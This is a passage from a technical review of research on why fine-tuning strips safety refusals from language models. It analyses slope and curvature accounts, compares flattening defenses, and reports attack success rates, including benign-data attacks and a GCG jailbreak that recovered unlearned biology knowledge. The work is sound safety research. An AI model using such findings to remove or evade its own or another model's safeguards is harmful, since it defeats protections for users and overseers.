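The warm-up prevented most of the damage from SAMSum and the database queries, and the model learned both tasks equally well. On SAMSum, it prevented more damage than the penalty on the first five tokens, which left the ASR at 23.1% when used without a warm-up. Most of the damage from these two datasets normally occurs in the first ten of more than 600 steps. A warm-up avoids this early damage, but it can't stop the damage from harmful examples, which push the model towards compliance at every step.

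Training settings can also make one model look safer than another. In the same study, fine-tuning on SAMSum raised Gemma 7B's attack success rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%. But Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Gemma with a quarter of Llama's learning rate, which may explain part of the difference between the two models.

### Slope, distance and curvature

Fine-tuning can remove refusals easily even when the model's safety behavior isn't sharp. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $s$ in a fixed direction. As with altered inputs, the margin falls by about $sa+\tfrac12 s^2c$, where $a$ is the slope at the start and $c$ is the curvature. Three made-up models, each starting with a margin of 4, illustrate different ways refusals can disappear.

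| Slope $a$ | Curvature $c$ | Distance until refusals fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 40 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

The model with a slope of 4 fails soonest, although its margin has no curvature. The margin of the model with a slope of 0.1 falls slowly and steadily, but an attacker who keeps training will still make the model fail. Only the model with a slope of 0 fails because of curvature, so measuring the margin's curvature would identify only that model as fragile.

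Sharpness measures can mix these causes. Worst-case sharpness includes slope when the model isn't at a minimum. If the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ for a margin $m$ with slope $a$, its second derivative includes the term $p(1-p)a^2$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. A steep margin therefore gives the loss some curvature even if the margin itself is linear. A correlation between sharpness and lost refusals could come from slope or from low confidence.

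Most of the explanations above concern slope or distance. He and colleagues choose examples whose gradients point down the slope. In plain gradient descent, a higher learning rate or a longer gradient moves the weights further per step, while a warm-up shortens the first few steps. (AdamW, the optimiser in both studies led by Qi, rescales the step for each weight, so there a longer gradient doesn't necessarily mean a longer step.)

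Even a sudden loss of refusals doesn't require curvature. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained on harmful examples, the ASR jumped from 22.4% to 76.4% between the second and fourth steps. If the margins of different harmful requests follow a bell curve and training lowers them all equally, the reported rates imply that margins fell by 1.41 standard deviations in the first two steps, 1.48 in the next two and 0.45 in the two after that. The decline is nearly steady for four steps and then slows. The bell curve is an assumption, and the steps may differ in size, so the calculation shows only that a steady decline could produce the jump.

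Pandey and colleagues plotted the weight changes during their fine-tuning runs and saw nearly straight paths. This is weak evidence for a steady decline, since their plotting method can distort shapes and the decline can be uneven even along a straight path.

However, slope doesn't easily explain the effect of some harmless data. He and colleagues found that the gradients of random Alpaca examples pointed slightly away from those of harmful examples, with an average cosine of −0.04. A small first step on such data should therefore make harmful answers less likely, yet training on it raised the ASR from 0% to 13%. The training may have reduced the probability of refusals faster than that of harmful answers. Alternatively, the slope may have changed direction as the weights moved, which would be an effect of curvature.

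## Does curvature explain and forecast the loss of refusals?

Curvature could explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals even when the data's initial gradient points slightly away from harmful answers. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that curvature bends the path of fine-tuning towards the few directions in weight space in which refusals are most fragile. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that extra safety training made a model's refusals about 100 times flatter, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still made the model answer more than half of harmful requests.

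### How training can bend towards lost refusals

In Springer and colleagues' argument, the curvature of the refusal loss determines how much a change in the weights damages refusals, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss changes the direction of training as it proceeds. A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how these curvatures combine. Both weights start at zero. Changing $a$ doesn't affect refusals, but moving $b$ away from zero raises the refusal loss by $4b^2$. The fine-tuning loss is $a+ab$, so its gradient is $(1+b,\;a)$.

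At the start this gradient is $(1,0)$, so training lowers $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. Once $a$ is negative, the gradient for $b$ is negative too, and training starts to raise $b$. After a short time $t$, $a$ is about $-t$, $b$ is about $t^2/2$, and the refusal loss has risen by about $t^4$. The rise is about 0.0016 at $t=0.2$ and 0.026 at $t=0.4$, so doubling the training time makes it about 16 times larger. A developer who checked only the initial gradient would not expect this harm.

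The general argument has four steps:

1. Near the safety-trained weights $\theta^*$, a small move $\delta$ raises the refusal loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix for safety examples. There is no slope term, because Springer and colleagues assume that the model starts at the optimum.
2. A few eigenvectors of $F$ carry nearly all the curvature. Let $P$ be the projection onto these sensitive directions. Moves outside them do almost no damage.
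3. The gradient $g$ of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in the sensitive directions at the start, so $Pg\approx0$.
4. The gradient changes as the weights move. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}H_{\text{ft}}\,g+\dots,$$

where $H_{\text{ft}}$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The term in $t$ avoids the sensitive directions, but the term in $t^2$ may not.

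The strength of the bend is $\gamma=\|F^{1/2}P\,H_{\text{ft}}\,g\|$, which they call curvature coupling. Putting the drift of $\gamma t^2/2$ into the quadratic loss gives

$$\text{rise in refusal loss}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{\gamma t^2}{2}\Big)^2=\tfrac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

If this argument is right, the sharpness of a model's safety behavior isn't enough to identify a dangerous dataset, because the danger also depends on $H_{\text{ft}}\,g$, which differs between datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that developers estimate $\gamma$ before training, although they consider the second-order calculation too computationally demanding to do themselves. A rough estimate may be feasible, because $H_{\text{ft}}\,g$ is approximately the difference between the gradients at two nearby points, divided by the step between them.

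### Gaps in the fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues present the fourth-power law as an explanation for sudden safety failures, but it is only a lower bound on the damage. At $t=0.1$, $t^4$ is 0.0001, so damage that grows as $t^2$ and has already reached 0.01 also satisfies the bound. Explaining a sudden failure would also require an upper bound to rule out earlier damage.

The proof also has a gap, because the quadratic formula in its first step has an error of up to the cube of the distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to $t$, so the error can be as large as $t^3$, which is greater than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. This matters in the two-weight example if the refusal loss rises by $4(b-a^2/2)^2$ instead of $4b^2$. The slope, curvature and coupling at the starting point are the same as before, but training now follows a curve along which refusals hardly change. At $t=0.4$ the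 damage is about 0.00004 instead of 0.026.

In the altered example, the sensitive direction rotates as the weights move, and the path rotates with it. An appendix by Springer and colleagues allows for rotation, but its result requires the coupling to be stronger than the effect of the rotation, and they didn't measure either one. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes how to look for a similar change in activation space by re-estimating the cone of refusal directions during fine-tuning and comparing it with the original.

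The assumption that the model starts at an optimum is also doubtful. Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model's answers exactly match the developer's ideal. They offer a weaker condition in an appendix, but it still rules out any slope in the refusal loss, since a slope would mean some small step improves refusals. Guo and colleagues make the assumption true by definition in their derivation by treating the model's current answers as the ideal. The "loss" then counts even a reworded refusal as damage, as the Fisher matrix does.

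A slope would change how quickly damage grows at the beginning:

| At the start of fine-tuning | Early growth of damage | Effect of doubling the training time |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal loss already slopes upwards along the path | $t$ | 2 times |
| No slope, but training moves straight into sensitive directions | $t^2$ | 4 times |
| No slope and no such movement, but the path bends | $t^4$ | 16 times |

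Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence of a slope. They scored each weight by the gradient of a judge model's safety rating, multiplied by an estimate of how much the weight is likely to vary. Then they added Gaussian noise to the 1% of weights with the highest scores. In Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate rose from 15.3% to 59.1%, while noise on a random 1% of weights raised it only to 15.6%. In Llama 3 70B, which is much larger than most models in this research, noise on the top 1% raised the rate from 16.2% to 56.3%.

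Ranking weights by slope should have been useless if the safety rating had no slope at the starting weights. But slope can't explain the damage from the noise, because its effect averages out over random changes to the weights. The safety rating therefore also seems to curve along the weights with the steepest slopes.

### Scoring datasets by overlap

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of their theory. To check whether only a few directions are sensitive, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers and used a random projection to compress each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices fell off steeply for every type of weight matrix. Some of this drop is automatic, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096.

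They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. For each weight matrix, the overlap score is

$$\text{OS}=(R\,\Delta w)^\top F\,(R\,\Delta w),$$

where $\Delta w$ is the change in the weights after fine-tuning and $R$ is the random projection. This is twice the quadratic estimate of the damage. A judge model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

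| Training data | Qwen3, full | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum (chat summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected for damage | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
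| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the overlap score separated the two bad-advice datasets and the openly harmful one from the three ordinary datasets. But it didn't clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the ordinary data, even though training on them was about as damaging as training on bad advice. This failure is serious because these examples look harmless, so a developer would need a score to recognise them. The score also fits the mathematics problems poorly, since training on them raised Qwen3's harmfulness to 3.42 even though the ordinary datasets had low overlap.

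With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which makes the original Fisher matrix less relevant. They also describe damage from fine-tuning as unavoidable, but LLaMA's harmfulness stayed at 1.10 after LoRA training on chat summaries or mathematics.

The overlap score can't forecast the loss of refusals in its present form, because it uses the finished weight change. By then a developer could test the model directly by asking it some harmful questions. Computing the score after the first few steps wouldn't solve this, since the theory predicts that dangerous datasets can have almost no overlap at that stage. The score also grows with the square of the weight change, so a dataset that moves the weights twice as far in the same direction gets four times the score. Springer and colleagues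 didn't correct for this or compare the score with the length of the weight change.

They didn't test the fourth-power law itself, which would require measuring the refusal loss at several points during training. If the law holds, the rise in that loss plotted against time on logarithmic axes should follow a line with a slope of 4, provided that "time" accounts for changes in the learning rate. Adam would complicate the comparison, because the theorem describes plain gradient descent.

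### A flatter model that still breaks

Guo and colleagues started with two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave each model extra safety training on either 256 or 10,000 examples, after which neither model answered any request in a benchmark of harmful instructions. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples for five epochs, or only 25 training steps. The results are averages over two runs.

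| Model | Extra safety examples | ASR before | ASR after 100 Alpaca examples | ASR after 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

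In all four comparisons, the models with 256 extra examples were less safe than the models with none. The models with 10,000 extra examples were safer than the models with none in three comparisons and less safe in one, but their attack success rate was always at least 59%. The attack success rate for a version of Llama trained with DPO rose from 0% to 67.0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, so the problem isn't specific to supervised safety training.

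Guo and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix in each layer, computed from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals. After training on the 10,000 safety examples, this eigenvalue was roughly 100 times smaller in most layers. Someone using it to forecast fragility would have expected the model to be much less fragile.

The fine-tuning was fairly destructive to Llama's general abilities. The Llama version with 10,000 safety examples fell from 63.1% to 47.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. Qwen's score fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%, so its results are better evidence that refusals are more fragile than other abilities.

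Slope in the fine-tuning data explains some, but not most, of the damage. Guo and colleagues used methods from He and colleagues and from Guan and colleagues to choose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. On Llama with 256 extra safety examples, He and colleagues' method lowered the final attack success rate from 83.0% to 54.2%. On Llama with 10,000 extra safety examples, Guan and colleagues' method raised it from 63.4% to 70.6%. Springer and colleagues would expect low-conflict data to cause damage if the fine-tuning path bends, but the damage could also come from large steps that carry the weights beyond the region where the initial gradient is informative.

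### What changed in the last layer

Fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples also changed the model's sharpness unevenly. Refusals became flatter still in the middle layers, but in the last layer, the largest eigenvalue for the feed-forward block's output weights rose 11.2-fold. In a comparison model trained on science questions, it rose only about 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly teaches the model to route harmful requests to a refusal at the output, and that fine-tuning disrupts this routing but leaves the recognition of harm intact.

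Sharpness was measured after refusals had failed, so the measurement doesn't show that sharpening came first. Testing whether sharpness gives early warning of the failure would require measuring it at several of the 25 steps.

Guo and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the last layer causes the loss of refusals. They gave the safe model and the damaged model the same harmful prompt and copied one layer's activation, at the position where the answer begins, from the safe model into the damaged one. They measured the refusal margin, which is the model's highest score for a refusal word minus its highest score for a compliant word. Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin. Copying it from the damaged model into the safe one made the safe model favor compliance.

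This result is weaker than it sounds, because only a normalisation and one matrix separate the last layer from the model's next-token scores. Copying the last layer's output therefore copies almost the whole calculation, and should restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage began. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat the last-layer copy as an upper limit and ask how early in the model a copy comes close to it.

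In six models damaged by harmful fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues found that refusal returned rather abruptly at a particular depth, around the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. Their copies covered every position in the prompt and every step of the answer, which may be why they worked at earlier layers. When they froze all layers up to that depth and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples, refusals almost disappeared again, and the point of recovery moved to later layers. Where the damage appears depends partly on which weights the attacker can change, so a sharpness measure tied to one layer could easily miss an attack through another.

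Qi, Wu and colleagues also located safety elsewhere. In ordinary models such as Llama 3 8B, the weights they identified as critical were mainly in the middle attention layers. In models that divide their feed-forward layers among many "experts", the critical weights were mainly in late layers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Guo and colleagues' results, because they looked at where sharpness increased during fine-tuning, while Qi, Wu and colleagues measured the original model's sensitivity. Freezing the critical weights appears to help against accidental damage. When Qi, Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a news task, ASR rose by 0.8 percentage points if they trained only the 10% of weights that scored lowest for safety, and by 10.4 if they trained a random 10%.

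### Refusals that come back quickly

The ease of restoring refusals is better evidence that harmful requests remain recognisable. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, it took 50 safety examples. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) offers an explanation. The gradients from different refusal examples point in almost the same direction, so a single well-chosen example can replace a whole batch.

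Guo and colleagues also made the damaged models begin each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". On Llama, this cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000 safety examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256. They take this as a sign that the refusal training survived. But a forced apology had much the same effect on the base version of Llama 2, so the drop could instead come from a model's ordinary tendency to continue an apology with a refusal.

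Quick recovery also fits the idea that refusals depend on only a few directions, since a short move along them can remove refusals and a short move back can restore them. But we can't infer from quick recovery how sharp those directions are, because a steady slope would produce the same pattern.

### Sharp in shape, flat in size

Springer and colleagues describe refusals as lying in sharp directions, while Guo and colleagues found that safety training makes them flat. Both claims can be true. Suppose safety training changes the eigenvalues of a Fisher matrix from 100, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.01 and 0.01. Every direction becomes 100 times flatter, but the largest eigenvalue is still 98% of the total. The low-rank condition of Springer and colleagues depends mostly on the eigenvalues' relative sizes, which haven't changed.

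Guo and colleagues also measured shape. Before the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. They don't report these shares after the extra training, so that training may have changed the shape as well.

The two accounts still imply different benefits from flatness. The factor $\gamma^2$ in the bound $\gamma^2t^4/8$ is proportional to the Fisher matrix, so a model that is 100 times flatter should take 1/100 of the damage from the same amount of training. But damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training about 3.2 times as long cancels that benefit. If the fourth-power law holds, even a huge reduction in sharpness delays the damage only a little. This could partly reconcile the flatness that Guo and colleagues measured with the fragility they observed, but it would also make sharpness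 a weak predictor of how long refusals last.

Even if the sensitive directions are few, they may not be specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, took the main directions in which safety training had changed five Llama and Qwen models. Weight changes along these directions were more effective than equally large changes along random ones, whether the training data taught mathematics or harmful answers. When they removed these directions from a mixed update, the model lost mathematical ability along with harmfulness. They derived the directions from differences between models, not from the Fisher matrix, so they haven't ruled out the low-rank condition. But a developer who blocks every sensitive direction may also block useful learning.

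### Does the flattening measure confidence?

The 100-fold drop may partly reflect more confident refusals, which could also explain why the flatter model broke so easily. This is an inference from how Guo and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix, and they did not test it.

Guo and colleagues used a common substitute for the standard Fisher matrix, the empirical Fisher, with fixed refusals in place of the model's own answers. Suppose that a model either gives this refusal, with probability $p$, or complies, and that the margin $m$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities. Then

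$$\nabla\log p=(1-p)\,\nabla m,$$

and squaring this gives a Fisher matrix proportional to $(1-p)^2$. With answers sampled from the model, the corresponding factor is $p(1-p)$, as in the last-layer formula. The empirical version is even more sensitive to confidence. If safety training cuts the probability of complying from 10% to 1%, the empirical Fisher falls by a factor of 100 even if the margin is exactly as steep as before.

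The choice of examples could exaggerate the drop. Guo and colleagues drew the 100 prompts from the 10,000 examples they had used for the extra safety training, and GPT-4o had written the refusals. The original Llama might refuse the same requests in different words, give GPT-4o's wording a low probability, and therefore appear sharp. After five passes over the training data, it would have learned the wording as well as the behavior.

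Lower confidence could also account for some of the 11.2-fold rise in the last layer, because $(1-p)^2$ goes up when a model becomes less likely to refuse. But this factor is the same for every layer, and the middle layers became flatter while the last one became sharper. The slope of the margin, $\nabla m$, must therefore have changed by different amounts in different layers. Measuring $\nabla m$ directly, on prompts that weren't part of the safety training, would separate the two effects.

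### A landscape that survives when refusals don't

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports a different kind of stability, in which a model's losses on individual harmful texts before fine-tuning on Dolly correlate with its losses on the same texts afterward. Across six models, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.995, compared with 0.01 to 0.55 for ordinary Dolly examples.

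The paper also compares loss landscapes for Llama 3 8B. The researchers moved the weights along two directions derived from gradients, computed the loss at each point of a 20-by-20 grid, and estimated the curvature across the grid. They define the structural difference between two landscapes as one minus the absolute correlation of their curvatures:

| Fine-tuning method | Difference on harmful text | Difference on Alpaca |
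|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.5% | 20.4% |
| LoRA | 12.8% | 72.0% |

They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the structure behind safety largely intact, and they use it in a method for restoring refusals. But the loss here measures how well the model predicts harmful text, not whether it refuses. In the same paper, LoRA fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests answered from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0% to 24.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. Yet Qwen's losses on harmful text before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.994. A model can therefore lose many refusals while this measure hardly changes.

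A correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so the structural difference would be zero if fine-tuning made every part of the landscape 11 times as sharp. It would also be zero if every peak became a valley, because the formula takes the absolute value. The preserved landscape therefore neither confirms nor rules out the sharpening in the last layer.

### A forecast that needs no curvature

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tests whether a simpler measure, the model's tendency to refuse the fine-tuning prompts before training, predicts the loss of safety. The researchers rewrote the prompts in a set of harmless examples in four ways and kept the answers the same. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in the four versions. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each version for 250 steps. The original model's probability of refusing the prompts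 tracked how much safety the copies lost. Training on the unaltered prompts did almost no damage.

A developer can make this forecast before training starts, using only ordinary runs of the model on the fine-tuning data. It also has a simple explanation, since training a model to answer requests it would normally refuse teaches it to refuse less. A curvature measure should have to beat this forecast on the same datasets. The comparison would need to include data such as Alpaca and school mathematics, which contain few prompts a model would refuse but can still weaken its refusals.

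## Does flattening the safety landscape make a model harder to break?

If sharpness makes a model's safety behavior easy to break, training that flattens this behavior should make the model harder to break, even by attacks the training didn't imitate. Training experiments can therefore test whether sharpness is a cause, provided that little besides flatness changes. But a method that flattens refusals may also make the model more confident, keep its weights closer to where they started, or damage its other abilities, and any of these alone could lower the attack success rate (ASR).

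### Early defenses that rehearse the attack

Several early defenses against fine-tuning attacks disturb a model during safety training so that it learns to keep refusing despite the disturbance. Vaccine (2024) adds damaging perturbations to the model's hidden embeddings, which are part of its activations. Booster (2025), as Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe it, simulates harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that this lowers its loss on harmful answers as little as possible. A short step of length $\alpha$ lowers that loss by about $\alpha$ times the length of the loss gradient, so for short steps Booster mainly reduces slope, not curvature. TAR (2025) also simulates attacks, but it trains the model to have a high loss on harmful text after the attack ends, so it targets the result of a longer move through weight space, whatever the local shape of the loss.

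Later tests of these defenses were mostly disappointing. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolly, and it then gave harmful answers to 25.5% of harmful requests. Vaccine reduced that rate to 21.3%, but it also reduced the model's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 72.4% to 39.5%. Vaccine did better on Qwen2.5 7B, where it cut harmful answers from 24.7% to 19.3% and raised the mathematics score. TAR gave some protection in the worst-case tests by Hossain and colleagues, but it cut the model's score on a knowledge test by more than half.

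### Flattening refusals during preference training

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, flatten safety behavior more directly. Their method, ShaPO, applies SAM to preference training but perturbs only the weights that seem to matter for safety:

1. Train a linear probe to tell safe answers from unsafe ones using the activations of the last layer.
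2. Compare the probe's direction with the vector that each feed-forward neuron adds to the activations, and select the 1% of neurons that match it best.
3. During preference training, apply SAM's climbing step to those neurons alone, then use the resulting gradient to update the whole model.

The climbing step runs only on every fifth update to save computation. The selection of neurons is based on a test in which perturbing fewer than 0.5% of them produced over 80% of the worst-case rise in loss.

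The published results look impressive. On four sets of harmful requests from outside the training data, Llama 3 8B had an average ASR of 22.9% after ordinary DPO and 1.4% after ShaPO. But Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO that tolerates mislabelled examples, reached 2.1% without perturbing any weights, and ShaPO's best results appear to build on it. Other comparisons in the paper show what the perturbation adds to the same training method. These are average rates on the four sets, according to one of the two judge models:

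| Training method for Llama 3 8B | Without perturbation | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.8% | 26.3% |
| DPO with a separate reward model | 17.3% | 16.0% |
| Dr. DPO with a separate reward model | 2.3% | 1.3% |

The perturbation helped every time, but switching to Dr. DPO or adding a reward model to DPO helped much more. Perturbing random neurons hardly changed the DPO result (28.6%), while perturbing all the weights lowered it to 26.8%, almost as far as perturbing the selected 1% did. The benefit may be larger for weaker models. Pythia 2.8B's average ASR was 23.9% with Dr. DPO and 7.7% with ShaPO.

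Yang, Tao and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which was 14.95 after DPO, 9.50 after Dr. DPO and 6.25 after ShaPO. The attack success rate fell in the same order. However, Dr. DPO is not designed to lower the eigenvalue, so flatness may partly be a by-product of better training.

Another possible explanation is that ShaPO made the model more confident, since it also produced the largest gaps between the scores of safe and unsafe answers. Greater confidence makes the loss look flatter. Raising the gap from 1 to 2.3 would lower the curvature by about as much as the eigenvalue fell between DPO and ShaPO, even if the gap remained just as sensitive to the weights.

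Even if the flattening is real, it may not delay an attacker for long. Yang, Tao and colleagues estimate the safe distance in weight space as

$$\delta\approx\sqrt{\frac{2(\tau-L)}{\lambda_{\max}}},$$

where $L$ is the current loss and $\tau$ is the loss at which behavior becomes unsafe. If both stay the same, reducing $\lambda_{\max}$ from 14.95 to 6.25 extends this distance by 55%. The estimate applies only to the selected weights, and an attacker can change the others too. The paper tests new harmful requests and mislabelled training data, but reports no fine-tuning attack, optimised jailbreak or test of general ability. Its results are therefore better evidence that refusals carry over to new requests than that they resist attack.

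### Making removed knowledge harder to relearn

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tested flattening against attackers who change the weights. They studied unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, instead of refusals. An attacker can often restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on a few examples of it, so they trained the model to withstand a small harmful change to its weights:

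$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_f$ is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, and $\ell_r$ is low when it has kept everything else. The inner maximum is SAM's objective applied to $\ell_f$. For small $\rho$, it is approximately $\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|$, so the method mainly penalises slope. Curvature matters because it affects how that slope changes.

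Fan and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, using a standard method called NPO. They compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the loss. The numbers below are the share of hazardous biology questions each model answered correctly, so lower is better, and guessing would score 25%.

| Training | Before the attack | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
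|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| With SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| With random weight noise | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| With a curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| With a slope penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| With weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

Every kind of smoothing slowed relearning, but after 60 examples even the SAM model had recovered most of the knowledge that the attack restored to the NPO model. After three passes, penalising curvature worked better than penalising slope, which is the best evidence here that curvature matters. SAM's advantage over random noise also makes sense if only a few directions are dangerous. But averaging the weights from different points in training, with no explicit term for sharpness, did almost as well as SAM against one pass over 20 examples.

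Fan and colleagues showed flatness only in plots along two random directions. In those plots, all five smoothing methods gave a flatter landscape than NPO alone, but without a flatness measurement for each method, we can't check whether the flattest model was the hardest to attack. Random directions could also miss the steep directions that a relearning attack follows.

The defense also worked against attacks that the training hadn't imitated. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as news articles and school mathematics, undid less of the unlearning in the SAM model than in the NPO model. An enhanced version of the GCG jailbreak recovered much of the unlearned knowledge from the NPO model but none from the models trained with SAM or random noise. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the first few tokens of an answer, where the NPO model still behaved much like the original and the SAM model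 didn't. If so, SAM may have helped by making the unlearning more thorough, with flatness as a side effect.

SAM lowered the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 44% to 42%. The result also depended on the perturbation size, $\rho$. SAM helped little at $\rho=0.001$ and interfered with unlearning at $\rho=0.1$. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the same idea to models that process images as well as text, aiming to remove hallucinations so that they don't return after further training.

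### Flatter, or just less changed?

A developer can also use a flatness-seeking method during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights with ASAM and LoRA. The table gives results for their most heavily safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had an ASR of 0% and an MMLU score of 63.1% before fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| Fine-tuning method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
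|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

Guo and colleagues ran the same comparison with six starting models. After 100 examples, ASAM had a lower ASR than ordinary fine-tuning in all six. After 5,000, its ASR was lower in five, but on the standard Qwen2.5 7B it was 60.3%, compared with 57.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA had the lowest ASR every time.

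They say these gains occur because both methods limit how much the last layers sharpen. However, the main results don't include sharpness measurements for the ASAM or LoRA models. Also, ASAM seeks a region where the fine-tuning loss is flat, but that region isn't necessarily flat for refusals.

A simpler explanation is that both methods change the model less. LoRA limits which updates are possible, and it preserved general knowledge as well as refusals. This looks more like a small change to the whole model than a specific protection for safety. The training settings differed too:

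| Method | Learning rate | Examples per update | Updates for 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00005 | 20 | 25 |
| ASAM | 0.00005 | 10 | 50 |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 32 | About 20 |

ASAM made twice as many updates as ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate, so fewer updates can't explain its advantage. A fair comparison would still need to match the two methods on how far they moved the weights and how well the model learned the new task.

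The same problem affects AsFT, the method of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, which tries to keep fine-tuning inside the safety basin without widening it. AsFT adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss,

$$\lambda\,\|C^{\perp}\Delta W\|^2,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights and $C^{\perp}$ removes the part that points along the safety-training direction, meaning the difference between the chat and base models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to sort news stories by topic, with harmful examples making up between 0% and 20% of the data. On average, AsFT cut the share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, and accuracy on the news task rose slightly, from 83.3% to 83.8%.

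The direction used in the penalty may have little to do with this success. Harmful fine-tuning moved the weights almost exactly at right angles to the safety-training direction. If that direction is a single line in weight space, less than a millionth of the squared length of a harmful update lies along it, so penalising everything outside the line is practically the same as penalising the whole weight change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also tried penalising movement along the line, which didn't help. This result doesn't show whether the direction matters, because there was almost no such movement to penalise.

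The closest comparison in their paper is Lisa, a defense that also limits weight drift but reduced the average only to 14.5%. This is some evidence in AsFT's favor, but Lisa differs in other ways, and the paper doesn't report how far each method moved the weights or measure sharpness before and after training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues write that AsFT also resisted two jailbreaks, but give no numbers.

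AsFT, ASAM and LoRA can help a company that controls how its customers fine-tune a model. They offer no protection once an attacker has downloaded the weights and can choose another training method.

### Models compared at equal distances

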